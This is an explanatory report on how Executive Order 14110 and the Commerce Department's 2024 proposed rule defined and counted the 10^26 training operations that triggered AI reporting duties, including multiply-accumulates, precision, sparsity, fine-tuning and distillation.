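# How the 2023 US executive order on AI and Commerce's proposed reporting rule counted training operations

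## What did the 2023 order require AI developers to report?

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, a directive on artificial intelligence (AI), on 30 October 2023. It gave over 50 federal bodies more than 100 tasks, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Highlights of the 2023 Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence for Congress* (2024). One task required the Commerce Department to make the developers of the largest AI models report on their work to the federal government.

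The Federal Register's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) required reports on models trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations" (a 1 followed by 26 zeros), until Commerce set its own conditions. The order gave no method for counting these operations. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of Commerce that ran the reporting, proposed a rule in September 2024 that settled a few of the counting questions. President Donald Trump rescinded the order in January 2025, before BIS finalized the rule.

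### Parameters, tokens and operations

A modern AI model consists mostly of a long list of numbers, called parameters or weights. Training sets these numbers. A computer runs examples through the model, measures how far the output is from what the data contain, and adjusts the parameters to make the next output slightly closer. For a language model, the examples are text, which software first splits into tokens, each about the length of a short word or part of a longer one. The largest models have hundreds of billions of parameters or more, and developers train them on trillions of tokens.

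An operation is one step of the arithmetic in training, such as a single multiplication or addition. Most training today uses floating-point numbers, the computer's version of scientific notation, so the usual unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) use "training compute" to mean the total number of operations used to train a model. The total rises with the size of the model and the amount of data. A common rule of thumb for simple language models is six operations per parameter per token. By that rule, a model with 500 billion parameters would reach 10^26 operations after training on about 33 trillion tokens.

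FLOP, a count of operations, is easy to confuse with FLOP/s, the number of operations a machine performs per second. Heim and Koessler give the example of one Nvidia A100, a chip widely used for AI, with a rated speed of 312 trillion FLOP/s. At that speed, it would complete about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. It would need around 10,000 years to reach 10^26 FLOP, while 10,000 A100s would need a little over a year. Real training runs take longer because no run keeps its chips at their rated speed the whole time.

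Heim and Koessler estimate that 10^26 operations would cost about $70 million. They assume that a developer rents Nvidia's newer H100 chips at $1.80 an hour, a price they call rather optimistic, and they leave out staff and any computing beyond the main training run. At that price, $70 million rents roughly 39 million chip-hours, or 20,000 chips for 81 days.

The order's threshold for models was an amount of computation, 10^26 operations. Its threshold for computing clusters, the large groups of linked machines used for training, was a speed, a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second. A cluster that actually ran at that speed would need about 320,000 A100s and would perform 10^26 operations in a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days.

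### Why regulators counted compute

The government was worried about what models could do, but a reporting threshold based on capability would often take effect too late. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) points out that developers often discover what a model can do only after they have trained it, or even released it. By then, someone may already have stolen or misused it. A government that wants advance notice needs a threshold based on a quantity that developers can know in advance.

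Training compute fits that need because of scaling laws, the empirical finding that a model's loss (its error in predicting data such as text) falls along a fairly predictable curve as developers use more compute for training. Models with lower loss tend to do better at practical tasks. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, the first and usually longest stage of training. Kaplan, chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, adds that pretraining loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows, in which a model learns skills such as writing code and solving science problems.

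Compute is also practical to regulate. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, contrast it with data and algorithms, the other technical ingredients of an AI system, which anyone can copy easily and without being noticed. Large-scale training is hard to hide because it often takes thousands of specialised chips in a big data centre that draws a lot of power. Heim and Koessler add that a cloud provider can check how much compute a customer used without looking inside the model, and that a high threshold spares small firms because large amounts of compute are expensive. A developer could stay below the threshold by training with less compute, but would generally end up with a weaker model, which was less of a concern to the government.

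Compute correlates only loosely with loss, loss with capability, and capability with risk, so Heim and Koessler call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) lists specific weaknesses: models for different kinds of data need very different amounts of compute, better algorithms keep lowering the amount needed for a given capability, and you can't tell from a compute figure how many people will use the model. Heim and Koessler recommend using the threshold only as a first filter, to determine which companies must give the government information, and choosing safeguards after closer study. The order mostly used the threshold this way.

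Heim and Koessler concede that no standardised method exists for measuring training compute, and that the resulting ambiguity could be a problem in regulation. They still call compute easy to measure, as supporters of compute thresholds usually do, and the California report refers to "fairly authoritative methods" for measuring it. Heim and Koessler argue that the details of the method are not critical because the compute used in the largest training runs grows about fourfold a year. That seems right for plotting a trend, where an error of a factor of two amounts to six months of growth. But for a company with a model close to 10^26 operations, the same error could determine whether it had to report.

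### The duties in section 4.2(a)

Section 4.2(a) required the Secretary of Commerce to impose two reporting duties within 90 days. The main one applied to "companies developing or demonstrating an intent to develop potential dual-use foundation models". A dual-use foundation model is, roughly, a general-purpose model that could also do serious harm. These companies had to report to the government "on an ongoing basis" about three subjects.

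- **Training plans.** Companies had to report any ongoing or planned work on training such models, along with the physical and digital security around the training process. Because the duty reached planned work, a company could owe a report well before it had a finished model.
- **Model weights.** They had to report who owned and who held the trained parameters, and how they protected them. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough hardware can run the model, so theft of the weights amounts to theft of the model.
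- **Red-team results.** Red-teaming is structured testing in which people attack a system to find its flaws. The National Institute of Standards and Technology was to write guidance for such tests. Until it did, companies had to hand over the results of any testing they had done on a short list of dangers: help with biological weapons, the discovery and exploitation of software vulnerabilities, the use of software "to influence real or virtual events", and a model's ability to copy itself. They also had to describe what they had done to reduce the risks.

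Section 4.2(a) required companies to report the results of red-teaming and describe their security measures. It did not order them to run tests, improve their security or hold back a model, so a company with poor security could comply by describing it accurately. Heim and Koessler at one point summarise the order more broadly, as requiring companies to conduct red-teaming and secure their weights.

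The other duty concerned hardware and applied to individuals and other organisations as well as companies. Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a "potential large-scale computing cluster" had to report its existence, location and computing power.

### The Defense Production Act

Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 statute that gives the president powers over industry for the sake of national defence. A duty to disclose, with no duty to act, suited this law because one of its provisions lets the president obtain information and reports from "any person", "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", as far as the president thinks necessary or appropriate for carrying out the Act. An earlier executive order had delegated this power to the Commerce Department, which delegated it to BIS. PolicyRisk's *Title 50, §4555*, a plain-language guide to the provision, lists the penalty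 for wilful disobedience as a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in jail, or both. Under the same provision, the government may not release confidential information that companies submit unless the president decides that withholding it would harm national defence.

This use of the Act was disputed. At a hearing in the U.S. House of Representatives, one member objected that Congress had chosen not to let the administration regulate AI differently from other technologies, and that the order did so anyway by invoking the Act's emergency powers. The objection seems stronger when applied to the order's purpose than to the president's power to demand reports. The statute plainly grants that power, but only for purposes related to defence production.

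BIS evidently saw the need to make that connection, because the background to its proposed rule (Federal Register, 2024) explained at length that makers of military equipment, signals-intelligence devices and cybersecurity software already used AI. It said the government therefore needed to know how many companies were building dual-use foundation models, and how reliable and secure those models were. BIS also cited a sentence in the Act that expressly covers studies of whether American industry can support the national defence.

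### A definition in section 3(k), a threshold in section 4.2(b)

Section 3(k) of the order defines a dual-use foundation model, and the definition does not depend on the number of operations used in training. Accounts of the order often confuse this section with a separate passage that has a different purpose. Under the definition, the model is "trained on broad data", generally uses self-supervision (learning from raw data without human labels), "contains at least tens of billions of parameters" and works across a wide range of contexts. It must also perform well, or be easily modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order gives three examples: making it much easier for non-experts to build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; enabling powerful cyberattacks; and evading human control through deception. A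 model still meets the definition if safeguards block users from its dangerous abilities.

Section 4.2(b) required the Secretary of Commerce to define, and regularly update, the technical conditions under which models and clusters had to be reported. Interim conditions applied until the Secretary did so. The interim threshold for models was 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained primarily on biological sequence data such as DNA. For clusters, it was 10^20 operations per second in a single data centre with fast connections between the machines. Section 4.2(c) used the same 10^26 figure in a separate scheme, under which American cloud providers would report foreign customers who trained large models.

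*The LLM Mirage* (2026) points out that the order's logic concerned a model's effects, while its reporting trigger depended on inputs. The two tests can give different answers. A model with 70 billion parameters, real skill at cyberattacks and a training total of 5 × 10^25 operations would meet the definition in section 3(k) but fall below the threshold in section 4.2(b). Conversely, a huge weather-forecasting model could pass 10^26 operations without being general-purpose or dangerous. The order also set a special threshold for models trained mainly on biological data such as DNA, even though they hardly fit the definition's phrase "trained on broad data".

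In the background to the proposed rule, BIS wrote that it meant the requirements for dual-use foundation models that also met the technical conditions. The binding text that followed was broader. It would have required a notice for "any AI model training run" above 10^26 operations, without mentioning dual use. Developers would therefore have had to notify BIS based on the operation count, while BIS's follow-up questions would have reflected the definition of a dual-use foundation model. The developer of the weather model, for example, would have had to notify BIS and would then have received questions mostly about another kind of model.

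In September 2024, BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for models and clusters, and it noted that the model threshold was higher than "all or virtually all models in use". According to Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), the first model in its dataset with an estimated total above 10^26 was xAI's Grok-3. xAI released it in February 2025, a few weeks after the order's rescission, though much of the work on it presumably took place before then. For most of the time the order was in force, the requirement to report plans had the most practical effect.

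### Timeline

- **30 October 2023.** Biden signs the order, and the 90-day period for Commerce to impose the reporting duties begins.
- **26 January 2024.** Two days before that period ends, BIS issues a mandatory survey to companies it has identified as developing or planning potential dual-use foundation models.
- **11 September 2024.** BIS publishes the proposed rule, which would put regular quarterly reporting in place of the survey, and gives the public until 11 October to comment.
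- **20 January 2025.** Trump rescinds the order through Executive Order 14148, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records. With no final rule in place, the interim conditions have been the only thresholds in force from start to finish.

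## What counted as an operation?

The order defined operations but gave no method for counting them. *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the official text in the Federal Register, defines a floating-point operation in section 3(m) as "any mathematical operation or assignment involving floating-point numbers" and an integer operation in section 3(r) as "any mathematical operation or assignment involving only integers". People who estimate training compute normally count arithmetic, mostly multiplications and additions, but these definitions also include assignments.

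Both definitions depend on how a computer stores numbers. An integer is a whole number. A floating-point number is a whole number scaled by a power of a fixed base, so that a few digits can serve for very large and very small values. Higham (2020), in *What Is Floating-Point Arithmetic?*, writes such a number as

y = ± m × β^(e − t)

where β is the base, e is the exponent, t is the precision (the number of digits available) and m is a whole number from 0 to β^t − 1. With base 2 and four digits of precision, 6.5 is 13 × 2^(3 − 4). The next number up in that system is 7, so a computer using it would have to round 6.7 to 6.5.

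Section 3(m) describes a floating-point number as an "integer of fixed precision" scaled by an exponent of a fixed base, but sets no minimum precision. An operation that mixes the two kinds of number, such as multiplying a floating-point number by an integer, falls under section 3(m) alone, because an integer operation must involve only integers.

### "Or assignment"

An assignment stores a value under a name. In the programming language C, the line *x = 2.5* stores the number 2.5 in memory under the name x. The line involves a floating-point number but no calculation.

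C treats the equals sign as an operator, like the plus sign, so a C programmer has good reason to call an assignment an operation. Keil's *What Is a Floating-point Operation?*, a help page for people who program small embedded processors, has nearly the same definition as the order: any mathematical operation "or assignment that involves floating-point numbers". It explains that 2.0 is a floating-point number and 2 is an integer, which helps explain the odd phrase "whole numbers expressed without a decimal point" in section 3(r). Keil last reviewed the page in February 2021, well before the order, but the likeness may be a coincidence. The order gives no source for its definitions of floating-point and integer operations, though it cites statutes for some other definitions in section 3.

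The help page warns programmers that floating-point work usually takes longer than integer work. Assignments belong in that warning because copying a number also takes time. A FLOP count measures arithmetic, and the amount of arithmetic depends largely on the mathematics of the calculation, while the number of assignments depends on how someone wrote the program. A programmer can compute *y = a × b + c* in one line with one assignment, or store *a × b* under a temporary name and add *c* on the next line, which takes two assignments. Both versions contain one multiplication and one addition. The compiler, the software that turns a program into machine instructions, may then remove the temporary assignment or add others. Engineers measure the movement of numbers separately, in bytes per second.

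Taken literally, then, the definitions give no single total. Most of the arithmetic in training is multiply-accumulates, in which the computer multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a running total. Texas Instruments (2001), in the manual for its C28x compiler, writes this step as a = a + (b × c). This is ordinarily counted as two operations. Counting the assignment as a third raises the total by half, enough to bring a model with 6.7 × 10^25 FLOP by the ordinary count up to the threshold.

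But a developer could also count assignments in a way that barely changes the operation count. Training largely consists of adding up long lists of products, and a chip can keep the running sum in its own circuits and store only the final result. If only that last step counts as an assignment, a list of 10,000 products takes 10,000 multiplications, 9,999 additions and one assignment, which raises the count by 0.005%.

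The drafters probably did not want assignments counted at all. They used the same defined terms for computing clusters, whose threshold was a "theoretical maximum" number of operations per second. A cluster's owner would calculate that maximum by adding up the peak arithmetic speeds that chip manufacturers publish. Manufacturers do not publish a peak number of assignments per second, so under a literal reading the owner would have no ready figure to compare with the threshold. However, section 3(m) covers "any" operation or assignment, and lawyers normally assume that every word of a definition has some effect. Excluding assignments would leave the words "or assignment" with no effect. A company far below the training threshold could ignore the problem, but one at 7 × 10^25 FLOP would have wanted a written answer from BIS.

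### One total or two

The interim conditions covered models trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations". If both kinds count toward one total, a model trained with 7 × 10^25 floating-point operations and 4 × 10^25 integer operations reaches 1.1 × 10^26, and its developer must report it. The same model is below the threshold if the limit applies to each kind separately.

The threshold seems better read as a single total of integer and floating-point operations. It was meant to measure how much computing went into a model, and separate limits would let a developer do almost twice as much by splitting the work between the two kinds. No operation falls under both definitions, so adding them together counts nothing twice. The word "or" is the only real argument for separate limits, and it is a weak one, since a landlord who bans more than three cats or dogs probably does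 not mean to allow three of each.

For clusters, "or" has to be read differently, as a choice between the integer and floating-point speeds rather than their sum. A chip's peak speeds for different kinds of number usually describe the same circuits doing different work, so the chip cannot reach them all at once. Nvidia rates its A100 at 312 trillion operations per second for 16-bit floating-point numbers and 624 trillion for 8-bit integers, but no A100 can reach the two combined. At the integer speed, about 160,000 A100s would meet the cluster threshold, half the number needed at the floating-point speed. The floating-point figure seems the right one, because the order limited the threshold to capacity "for training AI" and developers rarely train large models in 8-bit integers.

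For models, whether integer operations counted mattered less in practice than the example suggests, because nearly all the arithmetic in training uses floating-point numbers. Training uses integers mostly for bookkeeping, such as computing memory addresses and counting loop iterations. Section 3(r) is broad enough to cover these operations, although FLOP counts exclude them. They also add fairly little to the total on modern AI chips, where one instruction can start thousands of multiply-accumulates. The drafters presumably included integer operations because a developer who managed to train a model entirely in integer arithmetic would otherwise have had nothing to report.

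### 8-bit and 32-bit numbers

Computers store floating-point numbers in formats of fixed length, commonly 32, 16 or 8 bits (binary digits). A shorter format leaves fewer digits for m in Higham's formula, a narrower range of exponents, or both. Developers once trained models mainly in 32-bit numbers. They later moved most of the work to 16 bits, and some have since moved much of it to 8. Shorter numbers take less memory, and chips process them faster. On Nvidia's H100, going from 16 bits to 8 doubles the rated speed.

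Section 3(m) sets no minimum precision, so multiplying two 8-bit numbers counts as one operation, just as multiplying two 32-bit numbers does. Changing the number format therefore does not change a model's count, as long as the model's size and training data stay the same.

If they ran at the same share of their peak speed, H100s would take about half as long to reach 10^26 operations with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit numbers, and renting them would cost about half as much. The move to lower precision therefore brought the threshold within reach of developers with smaller budgets, although the figure in the order had not changed.

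BIS already had a measure that adjusts for precision. It revised its export controls on advanced chips on 25 October 2023, five days before Biden signed the order, and the revised controls rate a chip by its "total processing performance":

total processing performance = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's peak speed in trillions of multiply-accumulates per second. The factor of 2 converts multiply-accumulates into operations, and the last term is the length in bits of the numbers being multiplied. A chip reaches 4,800, one of the control thresholds, with 300 trillion 16-bit operations per second or 600 trillion 8-bit operations per second. The A100, at 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, scores 4,992.

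Weighting by length suits export controls, which have to compare chips that handle different formats, but it would suit a training threshold less well. If training in 8-bit numbers doesn't damage a model, the model should be about as capable as if it had been trained in 16-bit numbers. Weighting would halve its operation count, even though the government had just as much reason to want to know about it. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, also held that precision should not matter. The argument weakens for very short formats, where rounding errors start to harm training and each operation contributes less to the finished model.

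### From "integer or floating-point" to "computational"

BIS changed the unit in a proposed rule published in the Federal Register in September 2024. The rule would have applied to training runs using more than 10^26 "computational operations (e.g., integer or floating-point operations)". With "e.g.", the rule lists the order's two kinds of operation only as examples, which leaves room for others.

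BIS's first AI chip controls, from October 2022, suggest which other operations the proposed rule might have counted. Those controls counted fixed-point operations, on numbers whose decimal point stays in one place, and bitwise operations, which act directly on binary digits. Researchers have built neural networks whose weights are all +1 or −1, in which simple comparisons of bits can replace most multiplications. Someone who trained a very large model this way could have argued under the order that comparing bits is not a mathematical operation on integers, but that argument would have been much harder to make under the proposed rule.

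The new phrase also favours a single total, because it gives integer and floating-point operations as two examples of the same thing. On that reading, a developer would have to notify BIS once the two together exceeded 10^26.

BIS did not carry over the order's two definitions. The proposed rule defines terms including "AI model", "company" and "training run", but does not define any kind of operation. BIS copied several other definitions from the order almost word for word, including those of AI red-teaming and dual-use foundation model, so it probably left these two out on purpose. It did not explain the omission or the new phrase.

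Dropping the definitions removed the words "or assignment", but it did not by itself exclude assignments. "Computational" is, if anything, broader than "mathematical", and could cover storing a number. However, a note further down the page counts the calculation D = A × B + C as two operations. The calculation contains a multiplication, an addition and an assignment to D, so a count of two means that the assignment is not counted.

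BIS used the broader term again in a January 2025 export rule on the weights of advanced models. The rule set its threshold at 10^26 "computation operations", according to *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, a summary by the law firm Perkins Coie.

### Note 1 and the multiply-accumulate

Note 1 to paragraph (a)(1) states that one multiply-accumulate "should be counted as two operations", which it describes as consistent with industry conventions. Paragraph (a)(1) contains both thresholds, so the note would have applied to training runs as well as clusters.

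Multiply-accumulates make up almost all the arithmetic in training, so counting each one as a single operation instead of two roughly halves the total for a training run.

It is natural to count a multiply-accumulate as two operations, since it contains a multiplication and an addition. Chip manufacturers count it this way when they state peak speeds. The familiar rule that training takes six operations per parameter per token also depends on this count. The rule allows three multiply-accumulates for each parameter and token, one to run the text through the model and two to work out how to adjust the parameters. If each multiply-accumulate counted as one operation, the rule would be three operations per parameter per token.

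A multiplication followed by an addition can also reasonably be counted as one operation. Many processors carry out both with a single instruction, and engineers often treat the pair as a unit. Texas Instruments, for example, refers to "a multiply–accumulate operation". Some software for measuring the size of neural networks also counts multiply-accumulates, but may still label the result FLOPs. A developer who copied that figure into a report would give half the count obtained by counting the multiplication and addition separately.

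Instructions are no better as a unit. The C28x compiler supports an instruction that performs two multiply-accumulates at once on neighbouring pairs of integers. This one instruction contains four operations under Note 1, or six if each assignment also counts.

The order did not specify whether a multiplication and an addition combined in one step count as one operation or two. Its definition covers "any mathematical operation", which fits both the individual calculations and the combined step, so a company could have defended either count while the interim conditions applied.

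Note 1 almost certainly comes from the export controls of October 2023. The technical notes on total processing performance explain the 2 in the formula by an "industry convention of counting one multiply-accumulate computation, D = A × B + C", as two operations. The proposed rule also appeals to industry convention, and it uses the same phrase, "one multiply-accumulate computation", and the same equation with the same four letters. BIS wrote both texts, though the proposed rule does not cite the controls.

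The convention was fairly new in BIS's own rules. For certain processing units, including those that perform multiply-accumulates, the October 2022 version of the controls counted 2N − 1 operations for each output based on N inputs. A multiply-accumulate has three inputs (A, B and C), so the formula, read literally, gave five operations. BIS replaced it a year later.

In the export controls, the convention is "for purpose of datasheets", the documents in which manufacturers state a chip's maximum speed. In the proposed rule, Note 1 drops that limit and applies the convention to the total for a training run. BIS kept the formula's factor of 2 but left out the bit length, so an 8-bit operation would still have counted the same as a 32-bit one.

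Note 1 does not limit the formula D = A × B + C to single numbers. Chip designers also use it for grids of numbers, called matrices. When each letter stands for a four-by-four matrix, the calculation contains 64 multiplications and 64 additions. Counting all of that as two operations would contradict the industry convention the note relies on, so this gap is more theoretical than practical. The note also doesn't specify how to count functions such as exponentials, which appear throughout language models and may take a chip several steps to compute. These functions make up a small share of the arithmetic, and most estimates ignore them.

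### Sparsity

Multiplying by zero always gives zero, so a chip can skip those multiplications if it has a record of where the zeros are, a technique known as sparsity. Nvidia's recent AI chips support a version in which two of every four neighbouring weights are zero. Skipping the multiplications for those two makes the calculation up to twice as fast, so datasheets often list two speeds. The A100's speeds with 16-bit numbers are 312 trillion operations per second without sparsity and 624 trillion with it, but the higher figure includes multiplications the chip never performs.

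The proposed rule set the cluster threshold at a theoretical maximum of more than 10^20 operations per second "for AI training, without sparsity". A cluster's owner would therefore have used the lower speed, and it would have taken twice as many A100s to reach the threshold as with the higher one. The order did not mention sparsity. Its phrase "theoretical maximum computing capacity" could suggest the higher speed, although companies mostly use this kind of sparsity to run finished models, not to train them. Here too BIS seems to have borrowed from its export controls, which since 2022 have required manufacturers to use the speed for matrices "without sparsity".

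The threshold for training runs does not include the words "without sparsity." BIS may have thought of sparsity only as a problem with advertised speeds, which do not affect a count of operations performed. The threshold applies to a training run "using" more than 10^26 operations, which suggests that multiplications a chip skips do not count. On that reading, however, the total depends on the chip. If two developers train identical models in which half the weights are zero, the one whose chips multiply by the zeros performs about twice as many operations as the one whose chips skip them. Counting the skipped multiplications would treat both developers alike, but it would include operations that one of them never performed.

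Few developers trained large models this way in 2024, so the gap would have affected few reports. But AI researchers also use "sparse" to describe mixture-of-experts models, which were already common. These models contain many separate blocks of parameters and send each token through only a few of them. A model with a trillion parameters might use 100 billion for any one token. Its developer would normally apply the six-operations rule to the 100 billion, because the other parameters aren't used for that token. If someone at BIS or a company had carried the words "without sparsity" over to training runs and counted all trillion parameters, the result would have been ten times too high.

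## Which work on a model counted as training?

Even a developer who knew how to count operations had to decide which ones to include. Training a modern model takes several stages, some of the data may come from other models, and many developers start from a model that someone else trained. The order and the proposed rule used three different wordings for the total to be counted.

| Text | Wording | What the 10^26 operations belong to |
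|---|---|---|
| Order, section 4.2(b) | a model that "was trained using" them | a model, over its whole history |
| Order, section 4.2(c) | a model that "requires" them | a model, according to its needs |
| Proposed rule | "any AI model training run using" them | an activity |

The phrase "was trained using" in section 4.2(b) does not specify a stage of training, a time period or who did the training. Read naturally, it covers all the computing that shaped the model's parameters, even if three companies did the work over two years.

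Section 4.2(c), part of the separate scheme for cloud providers, covered models that required more than 10^26 operations, whereas section 4.2(b) covered any model that "was trained using" more than that number. If a developer spent 1.1 × 10^26 operations on a model when better settings would have produced an equally good one with 9 × 10^25, the model was trained using more than 10^26 operations but arguably did not require them. As printed in the Federal Register, section 4.2(c) also applied only if the customer trained the model on a cluster that met the order's thresholds for speed and networking. A developer who split the work between two data centres, each too slow to meet that condition, could exceed the limit in section 4.2(b) and stay outside section 4.2(c).

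The proposed rule would have applied to anyone "conducting" a training run above the threshold, so it measured training runs instead of models. BIS seems not to have noticed this change, or not to have thought of it as one. Elsewhere in the same Federal Register notice, it refers to companies "with models or clusters exceeding the technical thresholds", as if the threshold still applied to models. The two measures agree when a model is trained in a single run, but differ when training has stages.

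### One training run or several

The order does not define training, but the proposed rule defines "training or training run" as "any process by which an AI model learns from data using computing power", and includes techniques used in pre-training and fine-tuning. Pre-training gives a language model its general abilities by having it predict the next token across a very large amount of text. Fine-tuning continues training on a smaller, more specialised dataset. BIS's example of fine-tuning is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's judgements of a model's answers guide its further training.

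Under this definition, a developer could not exclude fine-tuning on the ground that it isn't training. But BIS used the same definition for "training" and "training run", even though the first is a kind of work and the second is a unit that can be counted. The definition does not establish where one run ends and the next begins.

Suppose a developer pre-trains a model with 7 × 10^25 operations and then uses another 4 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning, for a total of 1.1 × 10^26. That total puts the model over the limit in section 4.2(b). Under the proposed rule, the developer must report to BIS if the two stages count as one run, but not if they count as two.

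Pre-training and reinforcement learning could reasonably be counted as two runs. Engineers commonly use "run" for a single job on a cluster, and they would talk about these two separately. Pre-training alone also fits the definition, since it is a process by which a model learns from data.

The case for counting all the stages as one run seems stronger. The whole sequence is also a process by which a model learns from data, and BIS listed pre-training and fine-tuning together as parts of training. Section 4.2(c) of the order had already used "training run" for the training of a large model, without mentioning stages. And if every pause started a new run, a developer could stop at 9 × 10^25 operations, save the parameters and resume counting from zero, which BIS is very unlikely to have wanted. Still, a company that treated its stages as separate runs would have had a reasonable defence, particularly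 because wilful violations could bring criminal penalties and courts tend to read unclear penal rules in the defendant's favour.

Whether the later stages of training counted would have affected few models when the order was being drafted. According to an article by writers from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, pre-training made up 90–99% of training compute when the European Union was drafting its AI Act. With a share of at least 90%, later stages could have pushed a model over the threshold of 10^26 operations only if its pre-training took between 9 × 10^25 and 10^26.

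That share later rose. According to the same 2025 article, compute for reasoning training was growing roughly tenfold every three to five months, while compute for pre-training was growing four- to fivefold a year. Reasoning training relies heavily on reinforcement learning and is a form of post-training, which covers the stages after pre-training. If reasoning training and pre-training ever used equal amounts of compute, a developer who treated them as separate runs could put almost 2 × 10^26 operations into a model without notifying anyone.

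A compute figure can leave unclear which stages of training it covers. In December 2026, Kaplan wrote that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year had used less than 10^26 operations. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cites a later clarification on Twitter that the figure includes reinforcement learning and the rest of post-training. Vladimir Nesov, replying to the post, guesses that OpenAI and Anthropic also keep pre-training models they have already built. If so, a training run may have no obvious end. A developer might release a model after 8 × 10^25 operations, then release two updated versions, each after another 1.5 × 10^25. The last version "was trained using" 1.1 × 10^26 operations in total, though no single round used more than 8 × 10^25.

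Epoch AI's article objects to adding the stages together at all, because a sum treats all operations as equally useful. It describes the order as summing pre-training and post-training compute, which is the better reading of section 4.2(b), although the order never mentions either stage. OpenAI's o1-high scored 77% on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, against 48% for GPT-4o. The article's best guess is that o1-high started from GPT-4o and that the reasoning training used less than 10% as much compute as GPT-4o's pre-training. Some of the gain came from letting the model think for longer when answering. DeepSeek's R1-Zero improved from 10% to 71% on a mathematics competition after reinforcement learning that used about a fifth as much compute as its pre-training.

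This criticism applies to both the order and the proposed rule, because neither weights operations by their effect. It applies most strongly to the reading that treats each stage as a separate run, because that reading would exclude from the total the operations that add the most capability.

### Fine-tuning someone else's model

Many developers publish their models' parameters, and anyone with the hardware can then train them further. Suppose one company publishes a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations and another fine-tunes it with 2 × 10^25. The result "was trained using" 1.1 × 10^26 operations, and section 4.2(b) doesn't distinguish between operations by who performed them. The second company would have had to report, even though it performed less than a fifth of the operations and might not know exactly how many the first company performed.

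On the literal reading, once a published model has passed 10^26 operations, every fine-tuned copy has passed it too, including one that a start-up adjusted over a weekend. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) reports that at the end of 2024 the model-sharing site Hugging Face listed more than 80,000 fine-tuned or otherwise modified versions of Llama, Meta's family of published models. None of them was known to exceed the threshold, and the order's reporting duty covered only companies developing potential dual-use foundation models. Even so, it is hard to believe that the drafters wanted a report for each copy of a model the government already knew about.

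The proposed rule handles this case better. It puts the reporting duty on the person "conducting" the run, so the second company would count only its own 2 × 10^25 operations and would have nothing to report. But the rule can miss a model whose total training exceeds the threshold. If each company uses 9 × 10^25 operations, the finished model has taken 1.8 × 10^26, but neither company has conducted a run above the threshold.

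Pistillo and Villalobos consider the order unclear about whether fine-tuning counts, and they worry that a developer could use it to disguise the training of a bigger model. They propose to count fine-tuning only when it exceeds 15% of the original training compute, in one round or several. The figure comes from a scaling law in a 2022 DeepMind paper on training language models efficiently. They estimate that loss varies by about 1% from chance, so a fall of about 2% is needed to be confident that a model has really improved. In that scaling law, a 2% fall in loss requires training compute to grow by a factor of

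0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144

or 14.4%, which they round up.

By this rule, the 4 × 10^25 operations of reinforcement learning in the staged example would count, since they equal 57% of the pre-training. The rule would work less well for reasoning training. If Epoch AI's guess about o1-high is right, that model's extra training was less than 15% of its pre-training and would not have counted, despite the jump in its scores. Loss is a poor guide to what reinforcement learning adds. Pistillo and Villalobos themselves cite a fine-tuning method that greatly improved performance on practical tasks with 0.1–1% of the pre-training compute. They also write that their rule would cover models developed with 1.5 × 10^25 operations, but this does not seem to follow, because such a model would need another 8.5 × 10^25 operations of fine-tuning to reach the limit.

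Pistillo and Villalobos considered a simpler remedy, the word "cumulative", which the EU's AI Act uses for its own threshold. The Act's preamble says that the cumulative amount includes pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning before release. They rejected the word for the United States because it would take in routine fine-tuning, which typically uses less than 1% of the compute of pre-training and is far too common for regulators to track. That is a real problem for small firms that adjust someone else's model, but a developer adding up its own work can easily include another 1%. The difficulty is who has to report, and the proposed rule already addresses that with the word "conducting". Pistillo and Villalobos never mention the proposed rule, which BIS had published months earlier and which expressly includes fine-tuning in training.

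BIS addressed these cases more directly in its export rule of January 2025. The rule's definition of "operations" included later training such as fine-tuning but not collecting and curating the input data, according to a law firm's summary, Faegre Drinker's *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule*. Perkins Coie describes a special test for closed models built from published ones, with limits of 2.5 × 10^25 additional operations or a 25% share. According to a note in the unofficial copy of the rule, AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), a controlled foreign-produced model stayed controlled after someone fine-tuned it. BIS could have included similar language in a final reporting rule.

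### Distillation

In distillation, a developer trains a smaller "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher". The teacher computes probabilities for each next token in the training text, and the student learns to match them. These probabilities carry more information than the text alone, so the student learns faster. Meta trained its small and mid-sized Llama 4 models this way, using a larger model called Behemoth as the teacher.

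If a teacher is trained with 3 × 10^26 operations and its student with 5 × 10^25, the teacher is above the threshold under both texts. The student's own training is below the threshold, but making the student took more operations than that training alone. Epoch AI's article lists three uses of compute: training the student, training the teacher, and running the teacher to produce its outputs.

Running the teacher can take more operations than training the student. Under the six-operations rule, training a student with 250 billion parameters on about 33 trillion tokens takes 5 × 10^25 operations. Running a model takes two operations per parameter per token instead of six, so a teacher with a trillion parameters performs about 6.7 × 10^25 operations when it processes the same number of tokens.

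| What the developer counts | Total for the student | Above 10^26? |
|---|---|---|
| The student's own training | 5 × 10^25 | No |
| That, and running the teacher | about 1.2 × 10^26 | Yes |
| All that, and training the teacher | about 4.2 × 10^26 | Yes |

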